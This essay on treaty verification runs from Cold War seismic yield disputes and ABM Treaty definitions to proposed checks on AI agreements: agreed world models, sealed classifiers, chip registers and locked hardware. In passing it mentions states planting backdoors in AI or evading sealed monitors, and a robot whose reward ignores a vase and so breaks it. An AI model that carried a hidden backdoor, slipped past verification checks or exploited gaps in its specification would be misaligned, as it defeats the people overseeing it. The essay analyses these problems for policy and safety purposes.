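In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the yield of underground nuclear tests, meaning the energy they release, to 150 kilotons. A foreign government could measure only the shaking that reached its seismometers, so it needed a model to estimate the yield from the shaking.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, explains the method. Seismologists measure the size of a particular wave, correct it for distance and for conditions at the recording station, and express the result on a logarithmic scale called magnitude. They then find the yield from

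M = A + B × log Y + bias correction

where M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants A and B come from explosions of known yield. For the United States these were its own tests and some French ones, and it had calibrated the formula for its test site in Nevada.

Nevada is a poor guide to the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. Semipalatinsk stands on old, cold rock that transmits those waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and without the bias correction every test there looks bigger than it was.

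### One explosion, several yields

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a published formula for each site:

Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

Semipalatinsk: M = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

On 14 July 1984 the Soviet Union carried out a test near Semipalatinsk. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, list its magnitude as 6.10. With the Nevada formula, log Y is (6.10 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.69, which gives a yield of about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. With the Semipalatinsk formula, log Y is (6.10 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.20, which gives about 158 kilotons, close to the limit.

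The American government handled the difference by subtracting a correction from the magnitude of each Soviet test. According to Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, it made no such correction until 1977 and then chose 0.2, although they thought the evidence supported about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Jih, Wagner and Shumway (1993), in *Statistical Study of Soviet Nuclear Explosions*, later arrived at 0.35. Applied to the 1984 test with the published Nevada formula, these corrections give:

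| Correction | Source of the correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | American practice before 1977 | 490 kilotons |
| 0.2 | American government from 1977 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Jih and colleagues | 180 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh | 140 kilotons |

The teams measured magnitude in slightly different ways, so the table only illustrates how much the correction matters. Washington kept the constants in its formula secret. The Soviet Union therefore faced an accusation based on a model it had not accepted and could not fully examine.

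An estimate slightly over the 150-kiloton limit would not have proved a breach. The Office of Technology Assessment compares such an estimate to a police radar reading of 58.7 miles per hour where the limit is 55. By the same standard, an estimate would have to reach 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation was likely.

### How a correction became a charge of cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. But the Office of Technology Assessment points out that the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error alone would produce such results. If a country tested twenty bombs of exactly 150 kilotons, and the estimates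 could be wrong by a factor of two, there would be a 92% chance of at least one appearing to be 225 kilotons or more.

Seismologists could also check the correction against surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared deep waves with surface waves for 33 Soviet tests. With the uncorrected Nevada formula, the deep waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk. Government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times.

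Critics of the Soviet Union distrusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes the 1977 change as a choice by the Carter administration to avoid challenging Moscow, which made tests of apparently 300 kilotons count as compliant. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, a 1988 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claims that the accusations of cheating were known to be false from the start. The argument about the model had become one about motives, because each camp thought the other had picked its number to suit its policy.

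Suspicion of Soviet behaviour continued alongside the technical dispute. About two years after the treaty was signed, the largest tests at Semipalatinsk grew noticeably. Some Americans inferred that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then begun to exceed it. Others suggested that it had moved its largest tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. Yield estimates from a seismic formula could not show why the tests had grown.

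The standard of proof also became stricter. In 1974 American officials considered an uncertainty of a factor of two good enough to verify the treaty. By 1987 they wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for a new American measuring system. A Pentagon official warned the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or less, and that the chance of three such tests all doing so was about one in 64,000.

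As a partial remedy, the treaty required each state to supply geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area once the treaty was in force. But the Senate withheld its consent, partly because estimates of Soviet yields were too uncertain, so the exchange that would have reduced the uncertainty never began. Many experts doubted the value of the exchange anyway, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

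They had reason to expect trouble with unsupported figures. In 1960 Soviet negotiators reported that an underground blast of 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced the same seismic signal as a 5-kiloton blast under the conditions of an early American test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter rejected the report because the Soviet side had supplied no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the report understandable now that seismologists know about the difference between the sites. It was evidence of the bias, but the United States made no correction for that bias until seventeen years later.

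### Two joint explosions

In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that each country measure a nuclear test at the other's site. Both would use seismometers and the new American system, CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and its rate of shortening shows how fast the shock is spreading. CORRTEX also needs a model of the surrounding rock, but it doesn't depend on the geology beneath a continent.

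The Joint Verification Experiment followed in 1988. It was meant to help the two countries agree on ways to verify the 1974 treaty, according to the White House statement on the Nevada explosion of 17 August (Reagan Library, 1988). Scientists from both countries were present at the Semipalatinsk explosion on 14 September.

Seismologists' estimates for the Soviet explosion agree closely, and both countries' data support them. Ringdal and Marshall put it at 113 to 117 kilotons, using recordings mostly from Europe, Canada, India and Australia. They calibrated their method on a single Soviet explosion from 1965, whose crater indicated a yield of 111 kilotons. They quote Sykes and Ekström's separate estimate of 115 to 122 kilotons, and Jih and colleagues later obtained 112. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a re-analysis, reports that a revised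 formula for the site very closely fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

The governments still disagreed about what to do with it. On the day of the second explosion, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). A few months earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had argued that seismic measurements would be about as accurate once the site was calibrated, and would not require foreign teams at every test.

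According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a new protocol in 1990 provided for seismic monitoring of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and for measurements near the explosion. It also permitted on-site inspections above 35 kilotons and set up a joint commission for questions about compliance. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, according to van der Vink and Paine, and it entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the United States never used the new rules to measure a Soviet test.

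This is good evidence that an experiment can settle a dispute about a model, but weaker evidence that the experiment ended the political dispute. The two governments knew in 1974 that calibration explosions would help, but they held none for fourteen years, until relations had improved. Even then, the Bush administration told the Senate it would need an undefined period of experience with the treaty before considering further limits on testing.

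Writing the limit in terms of what the states could measure would not have solved the problem either. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* describes a 1960 American proposal to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. According to the published formulas, that magnitude corresponds to about 11 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk. The same limit would have let the United States test bombs about four times as large as the Soviet Union could. A limit on an AI's network traffic could be just as lopsided if one state's power grid is much easier to disrupt than the other's.

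### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The same two states argued over the wording of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each to a small defence against long-range missiles. Both also had radars and interceptors for defence against aircraft, and either might secretly upgrade these to stop long-range missiles. The treaty therefore forbade giving such equipment that capability or testing it "in an ABM mode".

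The ban on testing was meant to be the easier part to check, because the other side can watch a test from a distance, while a radar's capabilities are largely hidden inside it. But the treaty did not define the phrase. The United States issued its own list of examples, such as firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile, but the Soviet Union did not sign it.

In 1973 and 1974 American observers concluded that a radar belonging to the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system, had tracked strategic missiles during test flights. This might have been a test in an ABM mode, or it might have been ordinary range instrumentation, which the ABM Treaty allowed. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body for discussing compliance in private. The Soviet Union denied any breach, and the radar activity stopped soon afterwards.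 The commission agreed on a fuller definition of testing in an ABM mode in 1978 and added rules in 1985 on operating air defences during missile-defence tests.

By the 1990s both countries wanted defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty limited only strategic defences, so they needed to define the difference between the two kinds. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed statements that set numerical limits. The statements allowed a system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range over 3,500 kilometres. A long-range missile reaches about 7 kilometres per second, so the speed limit on targets left a margin of about 2 kilometres per second.

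A proof checker would need these numbers, but they did not follow from physics. THAAD, an American system then in development, was below the 3-kilometre-per-second limit, while a naval system exceeded it. The states could not agree on a rule for interceptors above the limit, so they applied the same limits to the targets and otherwise left each country to judge its own compliance. The statements never entered into force, and the United States withdrew from the whole treaty in 2002.

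Better measurements could show who was right about Soviet bomb yields, but they could not have shown how fast a permitted interceptor should be. More precise wording gave the two sides something definite to check, though each had to bargain for it with its own weapons in mind.

### Why the gaps keep appearing

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states generally try to keep their treaties and that deliberate cheating explains few apparent violations. More often the text is ambiguous, a government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or circumstances change faster than it can adapt. They don't think more detail solves the problem, because precise rules create loopholes, and the parties need a way to keep revising the rules and an accepted way to interpret them.

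If they are right, most disputes about an agreed model would be honest ones that a good procedure could handle. The ABM Treaty offers some support, since a private conversation was enough to stop the disputed use of the SA-5 radar. A clear exception is the huge radar that the Soviet Union built in the 1980s near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one for early warning of missile attacks. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and admitted the violation only in 1989. A state could use a gap in a model as cover in the same way.

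A formal model removes one kind of ambiguity, because a sound checker always gives the same answer to the same question, but people may still fail to think of the question. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) connects this problem to the economics of contracts. People writing a contract cannot foresee every situation, find it impractical to write down every one they do foresee, and cannot always describe what they want in terms that an outsider could verify. Designers who specify an AI's objective face the same limits.

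Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and because the reward doesn't cover vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract didn't cover vases either would walk around it. The worker knows that an employer would object, and that customs and courts fill in much of what a contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building AI systems that can do something similar, by learning how a community would complete the contract.

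This would be difficult to use between rivals. State A and State B share fewer customs than an employer and a worker, and may have no court that both accept. An AI that learned to fill gaps from State A's officials would probably fill them in State A's favour. State B would then have to inspect the AI's judgement, which the agreed model was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Who decides when the model fails?

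Suppose State A's AI tries to send a command through a new satellite network that the model does not include. The states need a rule for cases the model does not cover. Under Proof-Carrying Contracts, the checker would refuse the action, because no proof is possible without a model of its outcome. International law has traditionally taken the opposite approach, letting a state do whatever no rule forbids. Refusing such actions is safer but would block useful ones whenever technology changed, while allowing them would reward a state for finding gaps in the model first.

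The model can also become outdated. State B might connect 300 new battery stations to its grid in March but add them to the agreed register only in June. State A's AI could disable one in April and still have a valid certificate. The states could reduce this risk by giving each version of the model, and every certificate based on it, the same expiry date. Unregistered systems would still be unprotected unless the AI had to avoid every unknown machine.

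It is harder to decide what follows when the model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts a 0.4% risk of failure when the true risk is 10%, State A's AI acts within the limit, and a hospital loses power. Treating the certificate as a complete defence would let State A benefit from every error it notices and does not disclose, but if the certificate gave no defence, State A would have little reason to submit its AI to the check.

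Since nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, the test ban negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. Two states could similarly treat a certified failure as an accident that the operator must stop and repair, provided the operator had reported every model error it knew of. That condition would be hard to enforce, but evidence of concealment would at least give State B a specific complaint.

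Somebody then has to apply these rules and change the model. The main options have different weaknesses:

| | Joint commission | Court | Expert procedure fixed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials from both states | Judges | A named expert or an agreed test |
| If the states disagree | The old text stays | The judges rule, if they have jurisdiction | The result applies automatically |
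| Best suited to | New technology and private complaints | Responsibility after an incident | Quantities that someone can measure |
| Main weakness | Either state can block a change | Slow, and often late | The states may dispute whether a question is technical |

#### A commission

A commission can discuss secrets and let a state correct its behaviour without admitting guilt, as the Soviet Union did with the SA-5 radar, but it cannot impose an answer. By 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, was calling the Standing Consultative Commission an "Orwellian memory-hole" for complaints. That commission took six years to agree on its first fuller definition of testing in an ABM mode. An AI developer may release several new systems in one year, so a commission would need standing authority to make small changes quickly.

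#### A court

Courts can decide a dispute without both sides' agreement, but they may read a term quite differently from the people who relied on it. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It damaged more than 40,000 computers at Merck, an American drug company, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. The United States and several allies attributed the malware to the Russian military. The insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace or war.

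The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action intended to do harm. A New Jersey judge ruled against them in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and that an attack through a civilian firm's accounting software did not qualify, whoever was behind it. The court also followed the usual rule that unclear exclusions are read narrowly, against the insurer. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

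So an operation that several governments blamed on a foreign military did not count as "hostile or warlike action" under the contract. That outcome is reasonable in insurance law, where the insurer writes the policy and the customer mostly accepts it. It would be less natural for a treaty that two states drafted together. A court could still interpret an ambiguous part of a model against the state that wrote that part, which would discourage deliberate vagueness.

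Merck waited four and a half years for the first judgment. A court that slow could award compensation for a blackout, but it could not guide a checker that needs an answer before the AI acts. Insurers responded by changing the wording of their policies ahead of future disputes. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required new exclusions for state-backed attacks in its specialist cyber policies from March 2023. Two states would similarly have to turn each judgment into a new version of the specification before their checkers could use it.

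#### An expert procedure

The fastest way to handle measurable questions is to decide at signing how to answer them. For example, the states could agree that the model will start with a 20% failure rate for backup generators and that inspectors will test 200 generators each year. If the observed rate is between 10% and 30%, it would replace the old one without either government's approval, so 50 failures would change the figure to 25%. A result outside that range would go to the commission.

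The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the use of six rivers between India and Pakistan, includes a version of this. Commissioners from the two countries discuss problems first. A neutral expert can then rule on listed engineering questions, and a court of arbitration handles other disputes. In 2007 a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, ruled on India's Baglihar dam. He accepted much of the design but required changes, including less stored water for running the turbines.

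The same treaty shows how the choice of procedure can become the dispute. From 2016 India wanted a neutral expert to consider two other hydroelectric projects, while Pakistan wanted the court. The World Bank eventually let both processes go ahead in parallel. In April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended its participation in the treaty. Using a neutral expert had helped the two hostile states handle a disagreement over a dam, but it did not stop their wider conflict from disrupting the treaty.

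An agreed model would probably work best if an automatic procedure updated measured quantities, a commission dealt with new technology, and a court or panel decided responsibility after a failure. The treaty would also need a rule for what the AI may do while a question is pending. If the AI must stop, State B can disable it by complaining, but if it may continue, State A has a reason to prolong the case. One compromise would be to suspend only the disputed type of action, for a fixed number of days, and limit how many suspensions each state can request.

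### Is it better to argue about the model?

The test ban dispute suggests that one advantage of arguing over a model is that outsiders can take part. Anyone with good seismometers could record the explosions. American seismologists publicly challenged their own government's correction, and teams in other countries made their own estimates of the yields. It is hard to imagine foreign scientists independently checking a claim about the intentions of a secret military AI.

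Disputes over the model can also happen at a better time, before any incident. Two states can count the servers that support essential services during a quiet year. If they start only after an AI has disabled one, each state will already have been harmed or accused, and the count will look like an attempt to assign blame.

Experiments would end some of these arguments too. Engineers could build a copy of a disputed substation, let State A's AI send it commands, and compare the results with the model's predictions. As with the joint explosions, both sides would watch the same event and keep their own measurements. Such experiments would reveal much less about rare failures or people's reactions.

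But each side would bargain for definitions that mainly restrict the other. Suppose State A has skilled hackers and a robust power grid, while State B has weaker hackers and a fragile grid. State A would want "attack" to mean lasting physical damage, which would leave its AI free to cause short blackouts. State B would want any unauthorised entry to count. Both could defend their definitions in technical language, just as each could submit a model that exaggerated or understated the risks. Testing on a copied substation would not show which definition is correct, because the two states might agree on everything that happened in the test and still disagree about whether it was an attack.

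A government that wants no agreement can also use a dispute about the model to avoid one. It can always cite some remaining uncertainty, and it can demand greater accuracy as the measurements improve. The states could make this tactic harder by specifying at signing how accurate the model must be and what each will accept once the model meets that standard.

Suspicion of the AI would also remain. Americans continued to argue about Soviet motives while they argued about the geology of Kazakhstan, and each argument intensified the other. State B could accept every number in the model and still worry that State A was running a second AI outside the check.

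Moving disputes to the model is therefore worthwhile when a measurement can settle the question and the states agree in advance to take it and accept the result. For any disputed term, negotiators could ask each government what observation would change its mind. If both can name one, the question belongs in the technical model, where experts can revise it. If neither can, as will often happen with "attack", the governments have to agree on the wording themselves and keep it in a part of the treaty that technical updates cannot change.

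## Would a government accept such a model and show it to its rival?

A government might accept a short model that covers a few systems and one kind of action, such as unauthorised entry. It would have good reason to refuse a detailed model of its power grid or command network, because a rival would learn from it where to strike and which actions the agreement does not cover. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and, according to an American official, on keeping humans involved in major military operations. No known official text from either government proposed a shared world model.

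### The game in ARIA's thesis

An appendix to Dalrymple's 2024 thesis uses a simple game to explain why rivals might cooperate. Each of two players chooses either a "safe" design, which uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of acute risk is over, or a "mainstream" design, which races ahead without that limit. A catastrophic accident has a payoff of 0, and winning a mainstream race without one has a payoff of 1.

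| A player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe, neither gains by switching, because that would lower its payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. The same is true if both choose mainstream, where switching would lower it from 0.28 to 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Both players prefer the outcome where both choose safe, but each will choose safe only if the other seems likely to.

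Let p be the probability that the rival chooses safe. Safe design then pays if

0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p)

This simplifies to 0.15p > 0.20(1 − p), so p has to be above about 57%. A state that puts the chance at 50% should race, even though it would rather nobody did. A credible check on the rival's AI could raise p.

The payoffs come from a few assumptions. Mainstream design has a 50% chance of an accident and safe design 0.6%. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins the race 5% of the time. The loser of a mainstream race keeps 10% of the winner's value, and the loser of a race won by a safe design keeps at least 99%. Safe design earns only 16.9% of mainstream income for ten years, which leaves it with about 66% of the total value after discounting.

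None of these figures is a measurement. Dalrymple chose 50% for the accident risk as the "minimally confident" value, a mathematical stand-in for not knowing. Changing one assumption at a time and recalculating the game gives these thresholds:

| Assumption | How likely a safe rival must be |
|---|---|
| Dalrymple's figures | 57% |
| A safe side racing alone wins 25% of the time, not 5% | 38% |
| The loser to a safe design keeps 75%, not 99% | 72% |
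| The loser to a safe design keeps 60% | 86% |
| The loser to a safe design keeps less than 49% | No probability is high enough |
| Mainstream accident risk is 40%, not 50% | 82% |
| Mainstream accident risk is below 34% | No probability is high enough |
| The safe period lasts 18 years, not ten | No probability is high enough |

A government that put the accident risk at 10% would therefore race whatever it expected its rival to do.

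### What the loser keeps

The 99% figure matters most for an agreed model. Dalrymple justifies it by defining a safe design as "multilateralist": the winner's AI would look after the loser's interests almost as well as the winner's own. Both states would already have to have accepted a specification, and the loser would need a reason to believe that the winner's AI was bound by it. The game therefore assumes that rivals have agreed on a specification, so it cannot show that they would.

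Suppose State B is unsure whether the specification would protect it. If the specification works, State B keeps 99% after losing to a safe design. If it has a gap that State A can exploit, State B keeps 10%, as it would after a mainstream race. The less State B trusts the specification, the surer it must be that State A will also choose safe design. With a 73% chance that the specification works, State B would need to be about 72% sure of State A. With a 44% chance, it would need to be certain, and below 44% safe design would not be worth choosing at all.

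Aarne and Petrie analyse a second game, in which two states have already made an agreement and one considers breaking it. Cooperation has no economic cost here, winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and losing is worth nothing. An unrestricted race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. If P is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win, the agreement holds as long as

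1.5 × (1 − 0.10) × P < 1

so P must be below about 74%. If winning were worth twice as much as the present balance, the limit would fall to 56%.

Aarne and Petrie's game is more hopeful than Dalrymple's, even with a much lower risk of catastrophe, largely because the defector has a smaller advantage. They expect quick detection to keep P close to 50%, while in Dalrymple's game a mainstream racer beats a safe one 95% of the time. A promise not to attack the other side's grid looks more like Aarne and Petrie's game, since a state that makes it gives up little commercial value. But the result depends on noticing a breach quickly, which would be hard if the breach were hidden access that nobody had used yet.

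### What a detailed model gives away

Neither game includes the risk a state takes by showing a rival how its country works. In the fictional case of the relay server, the verifier needs to know how likely the server is to support a hospital and how often the backup fails. If State A had the same two facts about every server, it could rank State B's hospitals by how easily it could disable them.

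A model of a military system would also reveal doctrine. Suppose State A uses an AI to help defend its command network, and the AI may act alone if its operators do not answer within ninety seconds. State B cannot check what the AI would do without knowing that rule. But once State B knows the rule, it can plan an attack that keeps the operators busy for ninety seconds, or one that ends before then.

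Even a model with no secret data would show a rival what the agreement allows. State A could privately run the open-source checker on millions of possible operations and pick the most damaging one that passes. Under the one-hour limit in the relay server case, that might be a series of 55-minute failures in different cities on the same night. Governments often keep their thresholds for retaliation vague because a rival who doesn't know the threshold may stay well below it. Publishing the threshold makes rivals less cautious but reduces misunderstandings.

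Arms control has long faced this trade-off between transparency and security. Aarne and Petrie hope that secure hardware would ease it, but they leave open whether anyone can turn the relevant arms control commitments into rules that a machine can check, and how to verify those rules without revealing other facts about the system.

### Showing only part of the model

One partial solution is to commit to the data now and reveal it later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a "cryptographic escrow" that another group had proposed for treaty declarations. A state encrypts its full declaration at the start and opens selected parts as talks progress, but it cannot change the parts that are still sealed.

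State B could seal a register of 400 protected sites in this way. If State A's AI later damaged one, State B could open that entry to prove that the site was already on the list. State A might worry that State B had padded the register with unimportant buildings. If 20 entries were false, opening 30 at random would have about an 80% chance of exposing at least one. But State B would also have shown State A up to 30 real sites, and State A's AI could not avoid the sites still sealed.

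A coarser model would fix that last problem. State B might have 200 important grid controllers and register a block of 10,000 network addresses that includes them. State A's AI would avoid the whole block, and a rival who tried a random address in it would have only a 2% chance of finding a controller. Avoiding the extra addresses would hardly restrict State A's AI, because it has few legitimate reasons to enter State B's electricity network.

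Coarse models work much less well for promises about effects. If the model shows only that some server in a large block supports a hospital, a cautious verifier has to assume that any server there could be the one. State A's agent could then never disable a relay server in that block, even if the hospital didn't depend on it.

State B could also keep its list secret and have a sealed device apply it. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that one country builds and the other must run on everything its AI reads and writes. The classifier would report only "permitted" or "not permitted", and the inspected country could not see how it works, so that it would be unable to evade the checks. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would add less than 10% to the cost of running the AI.

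If State A could test the device freely, it could uncover the secret list by submitting all 10,000 addresses and noting which 200 came back as forbidden. State B might limit the number of queries, but State A would still not know whether the device was protecting hospitals or shielding State B's own hackers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee, working on computers with no outside connection, could examine the cases that the classifier rejects. Both states would have to trust the committee with some of their secrets.

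Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar limit. State A could use one to hide its AI's weights without any loss to State B, which has no need to judge them. But if the world model were hidden, State A would have to accept restrictions based on premises it could not read. Secrecy is therefore a reason to prefer a ban on entering registered systems, which needs few premises, to a detailed forecast of harm.

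### Counting chips instead

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements avoid much of this difficulty by checking what goes into an AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them.

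The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI chip and how to count operations, but not on what happens in a foreign city after an AI sends a command.

One method in the survey by Scher and Thiergart might let inspectors verify limits on training large models without seeing the code, the weights or the data. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Answering users' questions requires sending only text between groups, but training one large model across many groups requires repeatedly exchanging updates for all its weights. For a model with 405 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, one full exchange takes about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 75 days at one megabit per second. Inspectors could check the switches and cables, and leave cameras behind.

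But Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, not attacks, so their treaty would leave existing models in use. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about four times as much training as the treaty would allow for a new model. A state could use an existing model to attack a power grid without breaking the limit. As algorithms improve, a training run of the same size will produce a more capable model, so the members would have to revise the limits.

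The right number is also open to argument. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that South Korean rules, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill all set the threshold for the most powerful systems at around 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. The higher figure is meant to help regulators decide which systems to examine, whereas the treaty would ban systems above its limit. But governments can negotiate over a number without revealing information such as the locations of their hospitals.

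### How soon each method might be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimate how feasible each method is and how long it would take to design and put in place:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Classifiers on an AI's inputs and outputs | Medium | 1–2 years |
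| Flexible hardware guarantees | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Provably safe AI, which includes guaranteed safe AI | Medium | 3–15 years |
| Agreed rules of behaviour, such as no military first strikes | Medium | 1–100 years, with a question mark |

"Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

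The survey dates from November 2024. AI has since improved at writing proofs, which has probably shortened part of the 3 to 15 years. But the rating covers only the technology, not the time two hostile governments would need to agree on a model. Reaching agreement could easily take longer than building the tools.

The last row comes closest to a promise not to attack. The developer would train the AI to follow the rule, without necessarily proving anything. Scher and Thiergart put no firm upper limit on the time because getting a very capable AI to follow any rule reliably may be as hard as the general problem of AI alignment. A state could also plant a backdoor in its AI or retrain it afterwards. To check for this, the other side would probably have to re-run parts of the training, which requires a lot of access.

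They add that countries may refuse such a rule because they fear their AI would stop putting national interests first. An agreed model would meet the same objection, since a general is unlikely to want a system that refuses an order because of, for example, a 1.1% risk to the enemy's hospitals.

Flexible hardware guarantees could make a promise binding. Ordinary verification shows what a chip has done so far, but its owner can stop cooperating at any moment. Aarne and Petrie also describe chips that enforce a set of rules and accept new rules only if all, or a large share, of the participating states have signed them. With such chips, State A could not quietly drop a rule that protects State B's grid, and each new version of the agreed model would need both states' signatures.

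Locked rules could also make a failure worse. If State A secretly found a way to unlock its chips, only State B's would still be restricted. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable. They are also cautious about weapons, because an owner might swap the restricted chip for an ordinary one when war begins. They describe a drone that verifiably refuses offensive missions as among their most speculative ideas.

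### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official contacts on AI between the United States and China grew quickly in 2026. At a summit in May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin talks between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi visited Washington in September. The two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

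The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not go into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two governments therefore share a term for the technology but have no public definition of it.

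US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most concrete commitment in an interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He said both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower statement, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work.

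As a specification, the understanding might look like this:

Launch(a) ∧ Major(a) → Approved(a)

"Approved" is fairly easy to formalise. A gateway could refuse any launch command that lacked an authorised officer's digital signature, and checking the signature would not require a world model. "Major" is harder to formalise. Firing a hundred missiles clearly qualifies, but whether disabling one server does depends on the effects, and the gateway would need a world model to forecast them. The rule would also allow an officer to approve a target every ten seconds without reading anything. It restricts only how a state may start an attack, so a state could comply while attacking its rival every day.

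Wider relations between the United States and China show little sign of a more detailed agreement. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

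Scientists from both countries have gone somewhat further than their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed five red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that others could verify. The cyber red line is defined by an effect, as a specification must be, but someone would still have to decide how much loss is "serious" and what harm is "equivalent". It also covers what an AI is able to do, so it would rule out many military systems that both governments probably want.

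The two governments may find it easier to agree on a definition through the new incident channel. GCSP suggests a standard definition of a critical AI incident, which could include autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, the theft of a model's weights and a significant loss of control. Incidents would have to be reported within about 72 hours. The definition would decide only when one government has to call the other, so imprecision would do far less harm there than in a proof checker.

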